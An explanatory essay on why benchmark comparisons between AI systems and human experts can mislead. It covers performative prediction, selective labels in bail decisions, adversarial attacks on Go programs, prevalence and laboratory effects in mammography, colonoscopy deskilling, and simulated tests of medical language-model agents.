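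The stable model isn't always the one with the lowest error either. In a toy example from Perdomo and colleagues, a prediction about a coin influences how it lands. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. Retraining settles on a prediction of 72.2%, which is also how often heads then comes up. A prediction of 75% has a slightly lower average squared error, even though heads comes up only 72.5% of the time, because the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable. In their other example, a bank charges risky borrowers higher interest, which makes them more likely to default. If the bank chose the model with the lowest error after deployment, it might choose one that pushes more borrowers into default.

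### Outcomes that nobody sees

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes how judges decide whether to jail a defendant before trial by predicting whether the person would fail to appear in court. If a judge jails someone, nobody can observe whether that person would have appeared. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the decision determines which outcomes are observed.

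An algorithm can look better than it is when its data include outcomes only for the defendants judges released. Suppose two defendants have identical records, and a judge jails one of them because of something he said in the courtroom. The algorithm learns only from the other defendant, who went free and turned up for trial, so it rates both as safe. It would release the man the judge jailed, which might be a mistake, but the data would never show it.

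*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with New York judges. It dealt with this problem partly by relying on the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, 18 of whom miss court, and strict judges release 80, 14 of whom miss court. The algorithm can start with the 90 released by lenient judges and pick ten more to jail, so everyone it releases has a known outcome. If seven of those ten missed court, 11 absences remain, three fewer than under the strict judges with the same number in jail. However, the algorithm also benefits from whatever the lenient judges noticed about the ten people they jailed.

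In one of the study's policy simulations, the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here chiefly means failing to appear in court. These figures require more assumptions than the comparison of strict and lenient judges, because an algorithm that re-ranks everyone will release some people whom judges had jailed, and researchers have to estimate what those people would have done. Judges may also have aims that the algorithm ignores, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups fairly. Kleinberg and colleagues found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and showed that the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities.

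This is good evidence that the algorithm ranked past defendants better than the judges did. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

But a court would get the simulated gains only if it followed the algorithm's ranking and defendants behaved as they did before. Judges who can see a score may use it selectively. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about hypothetical defendants, in some cases with an estimate of the risk of reoffending. The estimate lowered the probability of incarceration from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. The experiment used written cases rather than bail hearings, but it shows that giving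 judges a prediction isn't the same as replacing their decisions with it.

If the court does follow the tool, the tool determines whose outcomes will appear in the data for its next version. If it wrongly rates a group as dangerous and the court jails everyone in that group, the data will never include the outcomes needed to correct the error, and the model could still be stable. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this combination of missing outcomes and data that change in response to the model.

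### Opponents who adapt

Defence lawyers might learn which facts lower a defendant's score. Finding an opponent's weaknesses is a normal way to win a competitive game, and researchers can measure how much those weaknesses matter.

In the board game Go, the best programs are far stronger than human champions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position, and KataGo did not learn from its defeats. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it was already well beyond the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million.

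The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. KataGo therefore does far better than humans against ordinary opponents but worse than them against this one. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

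KataGo learned by playing against itself, and such rings seldom arise in normal play. In a comment on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a simple rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that the rule works in more than 99.9% of cases. The remaining cases barely affect an average over past games. But an adapting opponent can choose the shares tₖ in the case-mix formula, and so can favour the type of case on which the AI does worst.

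From December 2022, KataGo's training included some games that began from ring positions. The original adversary won none of its 50 games against a version from May 2023. But after further training against the defended program, the adversary won 47% of 400 games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three stronger defences. The last column shows how new attackers did when the defended program searched 65,536 positions per move.

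| Defence | Against attacks already known | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| More training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Stopped the original adversary | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Lost a few per cent of games | 42% |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | Lost 2.5% to the original adversary, with less search | 78% |

So the defences worked against known attacks but failed against new ones, most of which were variations on the ring that people find easy to counter. The defences did make attacks require more computation. One new attacker beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when the program searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against new ones too.

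Other games show a similar pattern. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) tested card-game programs that were closely matched against each other and found them 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though it ran that test only once per program. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a program for a cooperative cooking game scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. Such weakness isn't inevitable, since the same study found training methods that made programs more robust in another small game.

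Loan applicants and fraudsters can adapt to a model by changing the data it receives, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case of performative prediction. A fraud detector's score on last year's cases measures how well it catches people who had not yet had a chance to learn how it works. Most of medicine doesn't have this problem, since a tumour doesn't change its appearance in response to mammography software.

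## Why the human benchmark also changes

Radiologists' accuracy may change in response to mammography software. It also depends on whether they are at work or taking part in an experiment, how often they expect to see cancer, and what information they have. Any of these can change the AI's advantage over them even if the AI's own accuracy stays the same.

### Clinic and laboratory

Many studies compare AI with doctors who read old cases for the study, knowing that their answers won't affect any patient. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), by David Gur and colleagues, tested whether such readings reflect doctors' accuracy at work. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. The researchers compared their decisions with the original clinical decisions on the same images. On average, the radiologists did significantly better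 in the clinic (P = 0.035) and differed less from one another there (P < 0.01).

If this is generally true, studies that use laboratory readings overstate AI's advantage, and may even rank an AI above radiologists when it is less accurate than they are in clinical practice. This could help explain why AI outperformed radiologists on specially assembled sets of mammograms but not on the records of ordinary screening.

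Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, got the opposite result. Ten expert readers from the screening programme in New South Wales each reread 200 of their own past cases. Their overall scores tended to be higher in the test than in the clinic, and the difference was significant for three of the ten. Soh and colleagues point out that in two earlier studies with better results in the clinic, the radiologists had extra help there, such as ultrasound images or detection software. The New South Wales readers had the same information in both places, except when the researchers withheld earlier mammograms.

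However, the choice of cases may have produced this result. Each set was meant to include ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten they had missed, which fixed clinical sensitivity at about 50%. Expert readers normally catch well over half of cancers, so they would probably do better on a second reading of those 20 wherever it took place.

Where radiologists take a test doesn't seem to affect their results much. In *Radiologist Self-training*, 335 Australian radiologists read test sets at a workshop or at their own workplace, and the two groups' overall results did not differ significantly. But both groups knew they were taking a test, so the safest human benchmark is the decisions doctors made at work, which Google used when it compared its mammography system with radiologists in Britain and America.

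### When cancer is rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which volunteers searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

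Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in breast screening. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, under invented names, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. Fifty of these showed cancer, but they were spread out enough that only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one sitting of about three hours.

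The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were caught by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was caught by at least one. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though this difference could be due to chance.

The setting changed along with the prevalence, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. A cleaner experiment is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice if half of their patients suddenly had cancer, and a laboratory test with 50 cancers at 1% prevalence would need 4,950 normal mammograms. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, because people should try harder when they think the patients are real.

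They interpret the effect mainly as readers demanding more evidence before flagging a mammogram, much like raising an AI's decision threshold. But this may not fully explain it. If that were the only change, a standard model of such decisions predicts that false alarms would have fallen from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. With only 50 normal mammograms, chance could account for the gap. If it doesn't, the radiologists were also worse at telling cancer from normal tissue in the clinic, the reverse of what Gur and colleagues found.

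An AI with a fixed threshold doesn't become less likely to flag a given image when cancer is rare. The table compares the radiologists' results with those of a hypothetical AI with 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both settings.

| | Laboratory, 50% with cancer | Clinic, about 1% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 88% | 70% |
| AI advantage in sensitivity | −3 | +15 |
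| Radiologists' specificity | 73% | 80% |
| AI advantage in specificity | +7 | 0 |

The laboratory figures would lead a hospital to expect this AI to miss more cancers than its radiologists and raise fewer false alarms. In the clinic, it would miss far fewer cancers than they do and raise just as many false alarms. Because of the prevalence effect, then, a test set with many cancers understates the AI's advantage in sensitivity and overstates its advantage in specificity. If radiologists also concentrate less in a laboratory, that would make the AI's advantage in sensitivity look too large. The two errors in sensitivity may partly cancel, but nobody can tell how far without readings from the clinic.

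### Colonoscopy after AI arrives

Working with AI may change how well doctors perform without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can now mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works.

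*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the same 19 doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

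Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and searched less attentively when it was off. If this deskilling, or loss of ability through reliance on a machine, is real, the AI's advantage can grow without any improvement in the AI. For example, if the software working alone would have found adenomas in 30% of these patients throughout, its lead over the doctors would have risen from 1.6 to 7.6 percentage points.

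The fall was very uneven. The detection rate of the five female doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if some of those high rates had been luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors were probably missing mostly smaller or less dangerous growths.

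Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that the patients before and after differed in ways that statistical adjustment may not fully correct for. She also notes that the study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and point out that the later group contained more men, who have more adenomas. But Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the analysis, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

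van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, accept the figures but dispute that they are a reason to retreat from AI. A doctor who leaves some of the spotting to software may pay more attention to exposing the whole surface of the bowel, which could be a good trade as long as the software works. They want hospitals to schedule regular practice without AI and to track doctors' performance with and without it separately. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive result, and call for rigorous trials.

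A Norwegian trial has since found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

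| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high afterwards, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This Norwegian result is evidence against a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The evidence is weaker for inexperienced doctors. Their colonoscopies after AI came on average 17 months later than those before it, so their continued learning could have hidden some deskilling.

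Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at one Japanese centre, fits that explanation less well. As in Poland, its doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, but their detection rate without it did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the software. The doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years. Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore plausible, but the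 evidence for it comes from one short study, and two longer ones have not confirmed it.

### Which people, and with what help

Which humans an AI is compared with can matter more than any of these effects. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists reading mammograms show wide variation* describes a Swedish study of almost 1.2 million screening mammograms. The quarter of radiologists with the lowest sensitivity caught 63% of cancers on average, and the quarter with the highest caught 84%. An AI that caught 75% would beat the first group by 12 percentage points and trail the second by 9.

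Specialists can outperform other doctors on one measure but not another. Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, gave the same 200 mammograms to 21 radiologists who routinely read them and seven who didn't. Sensitivity was nearly the same, at 85% for the routine readers and 84% for the others, but specificity was 66% for the routine readers and 56% for the others. Compared with the second group instead of the first, an AI would look 10 points better at avoiding false alarms but hardly any better at finding cancers.

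The human benchmark also depends on whether the AI is compared with one person or a team. Suppose two radiologists each have a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%, and the clinic recalls a woman if either is concerned. If their errors were independent, the pair would catch 94% of cancers (1 − 0.25²) and correctly clear 90% of healthy women (0.95²). Real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so a real pair would catch fewer than 94%. Even so, an AI that beats one radiologist may not beat a European screening service, which normally uses two. Some services have tried larger teams. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) reports on 106,093 Dutch mammograms read by two radiographers and then two radiologists.

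AI can also gain an advantage when a study withholds information that doctors usually have. Radiologists normally compare a mammogram with the same woman's earlier ones. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most studies have found that this reduces false alarms without affecting how many cancers radiologists find. If a study leaves out the earlier images, the AI's lead in specificity will probably be larger than in a clinic.

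Readers can allow for such choices only if researchers report them. In *HumanVQA*'s audit of AI tests, all but two of the reports with a human baseline gave the humans' score, but only one stated the resolution of the screen the participants used. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use, or explain why they offer no human comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports from three AI companies against the whole STREAM standard, including its items on human baselines. All three companies gave some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

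### People with AI against people without it

Most hospitals that buy AI keep their doctors, so they need to know how much more accurate their doctors would be with the AI than without it. The AI's advantage over doctors working alone doesn't measure this. Doctors gain nothing from a more accurate AI if they ignore it, but they can benefit from a less accurate one that catches what they miss. MASAI compared screening with and without AI support for mammography, and several studies have made the same comparison for colonoscopy.

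When a study compares doctors with and without AI, it matters whether the doctors without it have used it before. In Poland, after the software was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when using it and 22.4% when working without it in the same months. Before it was introduced, they had found them in 28.4%, though the fall from 28.4% to 25.3% could be chance. For a centre deciding whether to switch its software off, the relevant comparison is with the 22.4%, while for a centre that has never used AI, it is with the 28.4%.

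Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because exposure to AI may have weakened the skills of doctors in the control groups. Across 44 trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. Zhou replies that one would have to check in each trial whether the control-group doctors had been using AI elsewhere.

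A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals largely avoids the problem, because it includes hospitals that didn't receive the software. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that the detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly selected facilities that received it and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that didn't, a difference of 4.9 percentage points in favour of AI. This is good evidence that doctors with AI find more adenomas than doctors without it, even if using AI makes them somewhat worse when they work without it.

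Finding more adenomas may not prevent more cancers. In *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of patients when they used AI and 27.3% when they didn't, but the extra adenomas were mainly tiny, and AI did not significantly change how often doctors found advanced ones. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) argue that the detection rate once predicted cancer because it reflected how carefully a doctor inspected the bowel. Software that points out tiny growths can raise the rate without making the inspection more careful.

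They also worry that AI distracts doctors from dangerous growths. In the Japanese study, high-grade adenomas made up 4.6% of findings without AI and 3.0% with it, and invasive cancers made up 1.8% and 0.7%. The counts in *Reply to Henry and East* make the first difference less alarming. In equally large groups of patients, doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, so the percentages seem to differ mainly because the AI group had more small growths. Doctors found 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, a difference that is harder to dismiss. The Japanese researchers reply that these cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, too large for software to make much difference, so the patients probably differed. A large randomised trial under way in Europe should show whether AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancers and deaths.

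## Medical language models: from simulated cases to patients

The colonoscopy studies involved real patients, but three medical AI systems that made headlines in 2026 beat doctors only in simulations, where an actor or another computer program played the patient. All three are built on language models. They ask questions and request tests, and two of them also plan treatment, whereas the model in the Boston emergency-room study only read what staff had written. Before a hospital can rely on these systems to outperform doctors, they would need to do so with real patients, in both unfamiliar and ordinary cases, and with users who may leave out facts or ignore the answer.

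### Three systems that beat doctors

MIRA, an AI agent developed mainly in Dresden and Heidelberg, works inside a simulated hospital record system. It questions the patient, orders tests and scans, makes a diagnosis and prescribes drugs. In *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Ferber, Hilgers, Höper and colleagues (2026) tested it on 574 emergency cases covering eight diagnoses, taken from MIMIC-IV, the public database of Boston hospital records. A second program played the patient, answering from the case notes.

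Physicians worked through 311 of the same cases. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA got 87.8% of them right, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of residents and specialists. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), instead attributes the 78.1% to six physicians. The published referee reports support The Decoder's version. They show that the original group had six members, four of them residents, and that the researchers added four board-certified physicians after referees complained that the six were unrepresentative.

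The physicians worked in Germany, and some were cancer specialists and surgeons at Heidelberg University Hospital, according to EKFZ for Digital Health, the developers' research centre. The study scored both the physicians and the AI against what the Boston hospital had recorded. Appendicitis is the same disease in Germany and the United States, but doctors in the two countries order tests and prescribe drugs differently, so the comparison of diagnoses is fairer than the comparisons of tests and treatments.

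One metric in an early version of the paper was especially misleading. MIRA matched 94.6% of the medicines patients were already taking, while the physicians matched 5.1% because a physician who wrote "continue home meds" scored zero. With credit for that phrase, the board-certified physicians differed from the hospital's record in only 11.5% of decisions.

Google's AMIE combines a program that chats with the patient and a slower one that searches 627 guideline documents and drafts a plan. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scripted scenarios, each with three visits. The patients were professional actors (Liévin and Palepu, 2025, *From diagnosis to treatment*) who communicated by typing. Specialists judged AMIE's first-visit plan appropriate in 95% of cases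 and the physicians' in 72%.

The physicians could consult the same guidelines, but AMIE's design makes it search them for every plan. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*, Julie Jacko of the University of Edinburgh calls the comparison "somewhat asymmetric" for this reason. She adds that many of AMIE's gains were in the precision and completeness of its plans rather than in clinical correctness. The guidelines were also British, while the scenarios were set in Canada and India.

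Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses a language model to play several doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who watches costs. In an example from The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-DxO boosts AI diagnostic accuracy and cuts costs*, a plain language model ordered $3,431 of tests and wrongly attributed the illness to an antibiotic. MAI-DxO's questions about toxins led to the correct diagnosis, that the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser, at a cost of $795.

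The journal paper appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system solved 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians solved 22% without textbooks or online references, and 36% with them.

| System | What counts as success | AI | Doctors | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
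| MIRA | Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% | +9.7 |
| AMIE | Appropriate plan at first visit | 95% | 72% | +23 |
| MAI-DxO, doctors without references | Correct diagnosis | 83% | 22% | +61 |
| MAI-DxO, doctors with references | Correct diagnosis | 83% | 36% | +47 |

Allowing doctors to look things up cut the lead of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, by 14 points. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that the system was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. When the study appeared in *Science*, Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) put the figure at "more than twice". Most of the change came from giving the doctors references. The system's accuracy was not much below the 85.5% that Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* reported for its best version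 in 2025. Even with references, the physicians worked alone, whereas in practice they would probably ask a specialist about cases this unusual.

### From tidy notes to untidy speech

MIRA's simulated patient answered from notes that doctors wrote at discharge, when they already knew the diagnosis. One referee called this patient a "perfect historian", who describes symptoms more clearly and logically than a real patient would. In response, Ferber and colleagues ran 933 checks on the patient program, tested it with questions designed to trip it up, and found it reliable. MIRA also did about as well when the patient spoke only French or German or acted anxious. These changes affected how the patient spoke, but the facts still came from the same orderly notes.

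AMIE's test with actors was harder. In half of the scenarios, the patient gave inconsistent information, had several illnesses, or both. But the actors still worked from scripts, so each case had a right answer that the actor could keep in mind. A real patient may not know that tiredness is a symptom, or may have come to the clinic about something else.

A study that Liévin and colleagues summarise has since tested AMIE with real patients. AMIE took histories and suggested diagnoses before urgent-care appointments at an academic medical centre. Human supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one. Assessors who didn't know which plans were AMIE's found no significant difference between its plans and the doctors' in appropriateness or safety. Wei Xing, the Sheffield researcher who also commented on the Boston study, told the Science Media Centre that the doctors' plans were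 more practical and more cost-effective.

AMIE had a 23-point lead over doctors with actors but no clear lead with real patients. We would expect this if the simulation had overstated AMIE's advantage, but the comparison is rough. The doctors in the clinic met their patients in person, while those in the simulation had to type, and the two studies may have used different versions of AMIE and different rating scales. The real-patient study is also a good result for AMIE, because matching doctors safely in a working clinic is harder than outperforming them in a simulated text chat.

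### Cases the model may have read before

Developers train language models on enormous collections of text. If that text includes the test cases, a model may repeat a memorized answer instead of working it out from the case. This problem, called training-data contamination, raises the model's measured accuracy without making it more accurate for new patients.

Both diagnostic systems may have been tested on cases that were in their models' training data. MIMIC-IV has been available to researchers for years, and MIRA runs on OpenAI models whose training data OpenAI doesn't disclose. At a referee's request, Ferber and colleagues warned readers that their results might be an upper bound. Microsoft's cases came from a leading journal, which prints the diagnosis at the end of each one. Researchers can hide that ending, as *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023)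 did with 302 cases from the same series, but a model trained on the published case could still reproduce the diagnosis.

A simple formula shows how much contamination it would take to explain a lead. Let c be the share of cases that the model has memorised, and suppose it always gets those right:

measured accuracy = c + (1 − c) × accuracy on new cases

If a tenth of MIRA's 311 cases were memorised, its accuracy on new cases would be (0.878 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9 = 86.4%, and its lead would fall only from 9.7 to 8.3 points. MIRA's accuracy on new cases would drop to the specialists' 78.1% only if 44% of its cases were memorised. For MAI-DxO to be no better than physicians with references, the share would have to be 73%. Contamination on that scale would be surprising, so contamination probably explains only part of these leads. However, the formula ignores partly memorised cases, which could be more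 common than fully memorised ones.

The Boston emergency-room study supports the same conclusion, because its 76 records came from a hospital's own files and the model still led. In the Science Media Centre's collection of comments, Midhun Parakkal Unni of the University of Sheffield adds that many real cases resemble earlier ones, so having seen similar cases is partly a legitimate advantage, as it is for an experienced doctor. The advantage disappears when a patient is unlike anything in the database.

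### From hard cases to ordinary ones

Journals publish cases because they are unusual. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* describes the *New England Journal* series as diagnostic puzzles with a definitive answer confirmed by pathology. The Decoder noted in 2025 that Microsoft's first benchmark contained only such cases. It had no healthy patients or harmless conditions, so it couldn't measure how often the system diagnoses a disease in someone who doesn't have one.

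The *Science* paper adds a set of more typical emergency cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%, according to EconoTimes. The AI did 3 points worse than on the journal cases, while the physicians did 11 points better than their best result there. This reduced the AI's lead to 33 points from 47, or from 61 if the physicians had no references for the emergency cases. The reduction is an example of the case mix effect described earlier, and most of it came from the physicians' improvement. The remaining lead is still very large, and it is the best evidence that Microsoft's result isn't confined to rare diseases.

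MIRA's lead also depended on the type of case. It was right in 98.6% of appendicitis cases and 92.3% of pancreatitis cases, but only 77.6% of urinary tract infections and 72.4% of pneumonias. Xing points out that the physicians also did worst on those two infections and that the gap was smallest there. Both infections are among the most common reasons for going to an emergency department, so a hospital that sees them at the usual rate should expect a smaller lead than 9.7 points.

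According to a referee, Ferber and colleagues also left out patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous, and every patient in the original set had been ill enough to be admitted. In response, the researchers added 80 cases of suspected pneumonia or lung clots to test admission decisions, and MIRA didn't miss anyone who needed to be admitted. But reweighting the cases can't provide an estimate of MIRA's lead on patients with ambiguous diagnoses.

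Part of MIRA's lead may also come from ordering more tests. It requested 51.1% of the blood tests in the patients' records, while the physicians requested between 28% and 35%. Extra tests cost nothing in a simulation, and the results arrive at once. Ferber and colleagues showed that MIRA exceeded the physicians only in blood tests, which are cheap and do little harm, and not in scans.

MIRA could also learn something about what the Boston doctors suspected from which tests they had done. If they hadn't done a test, the system returned "N/A", so a result meant that one of them had thought the test worth doing. The more tests MIRA requested, the more it could learn this way. The physicians in the study could have used the same clues, but they ordered fewer tests. Epic's first sepsis model benefited from doctors' orders in a similar way. It is unknown how much these clues helped MIRA, but researchers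 could find out by inventing plausible normal results for the missing tests.

### A model and the person using it

These comparisons leave out the user. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford included users in a study that *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that they asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having a medical problem at home. One scenario was about a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another was about a new mother who was constantly exhausted and out of breath. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use any source they liked.

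Given the full text of each scenario, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who discussed the scenarios with the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases. Participants who used their own sources instead did no worse.

Accuracy was therefore more than 60 points lower in conversation than on the written cases, although the medical knowledge needed was the same. Participants didn't know which facts mattered, so they left some out. The chatbots sometimes offered several diagnoses and left the user to choose. They also made mistakes, such as focusing on irrelevant details or suggesting the Australian emergency number. They told one user to lie down in a dark room and another, correctly, to seek emergency care.

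The experiment included no doctors, so it doesn't measure whether AI does better than they do. A doctor with only a participant's typed messages might have done badly too, although a doctor would normally ask about whatever was missing. The experiment does show that a model's score on complete cases can be a very poor guide to how well it will help a member of the public. The findings are weaker evidence about chatbots in general, since all three models came out in spring 2024 and were nearly two years old when the paper appeared.

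Doctors are better than the public at choosing what to tell a model, but they don't necessarily benefit from using one. In the ALLIANCE trial, Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned 82 physicians at seven hospitals to diagnose complex rheumatology cases with either conventional search tools or Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic system based on a language model. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports the results.

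| | Correct before using the tool | Correct after | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
| Conventional search | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |

Accuracy rose by 11 points with the software and by about 12 in the search group, so without the second group this would have looked like a success for the software. Microsoft's physicians did 14 points better with references than without them, so gains of this size seem to come from looking things up by any method. Yesil Science calls the outcome an acceleration of "confident mistakes", which seems harsh, since getting the same accuracy in less than half the time is useful. However, the trial also found overconfidence and too much reliance on the software.

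Other experiments have found a benefit. Liévin and colleagues cite one in which general cardiologists used AMIE on complex cases, and the quality of their plans improved in 64% of cases and got worse in 3%. In another, a language model improved generalist doctors' management of difficult cases, largely by prompting them to consider facts about the individual patient. Both measured the quality of a plan rather than whether a diagnosis was right, which may be why their results differ from ALLIANCE's. A model has to change the doctor's mind to correct a diagnosis, but it can improve a plan by adding something the doctor forgot. None of these experiments is as strong as the Swedish mammography trial, in which AI support helped radiologists find more cancers in women who came for screening.

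### Results that expire

AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Google had newer models by the time *Nature* published the study. Liévin and colleagues therefore repeated the whole experiment by computer, with one program playing the patient and another grading, to see how much AMIE's special design contributed. The table shows the share of visits that the grader rated favourably on some of their criteria.

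| Criterion | Plain 1.5 Flash | AMIE as tested | Plain 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Flash with AMIE's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about family history | 64.3% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Checks that the patient understands | 62.7% | 80.7% | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Most probable diagnosis | 87.7% | 91.7% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Appropriate management plan | 77.7% | 72.3% | 95.0% | 93.7% |

The Decoder concludes that the design helped the old model a lot and the new one hardly at all. That is roughly right for the conversation, but the old model scored lower on the appropriateness of its plans with the design and extra training than without them. A plain 2.5 Flash beat the complete AMIE on all four criteria.

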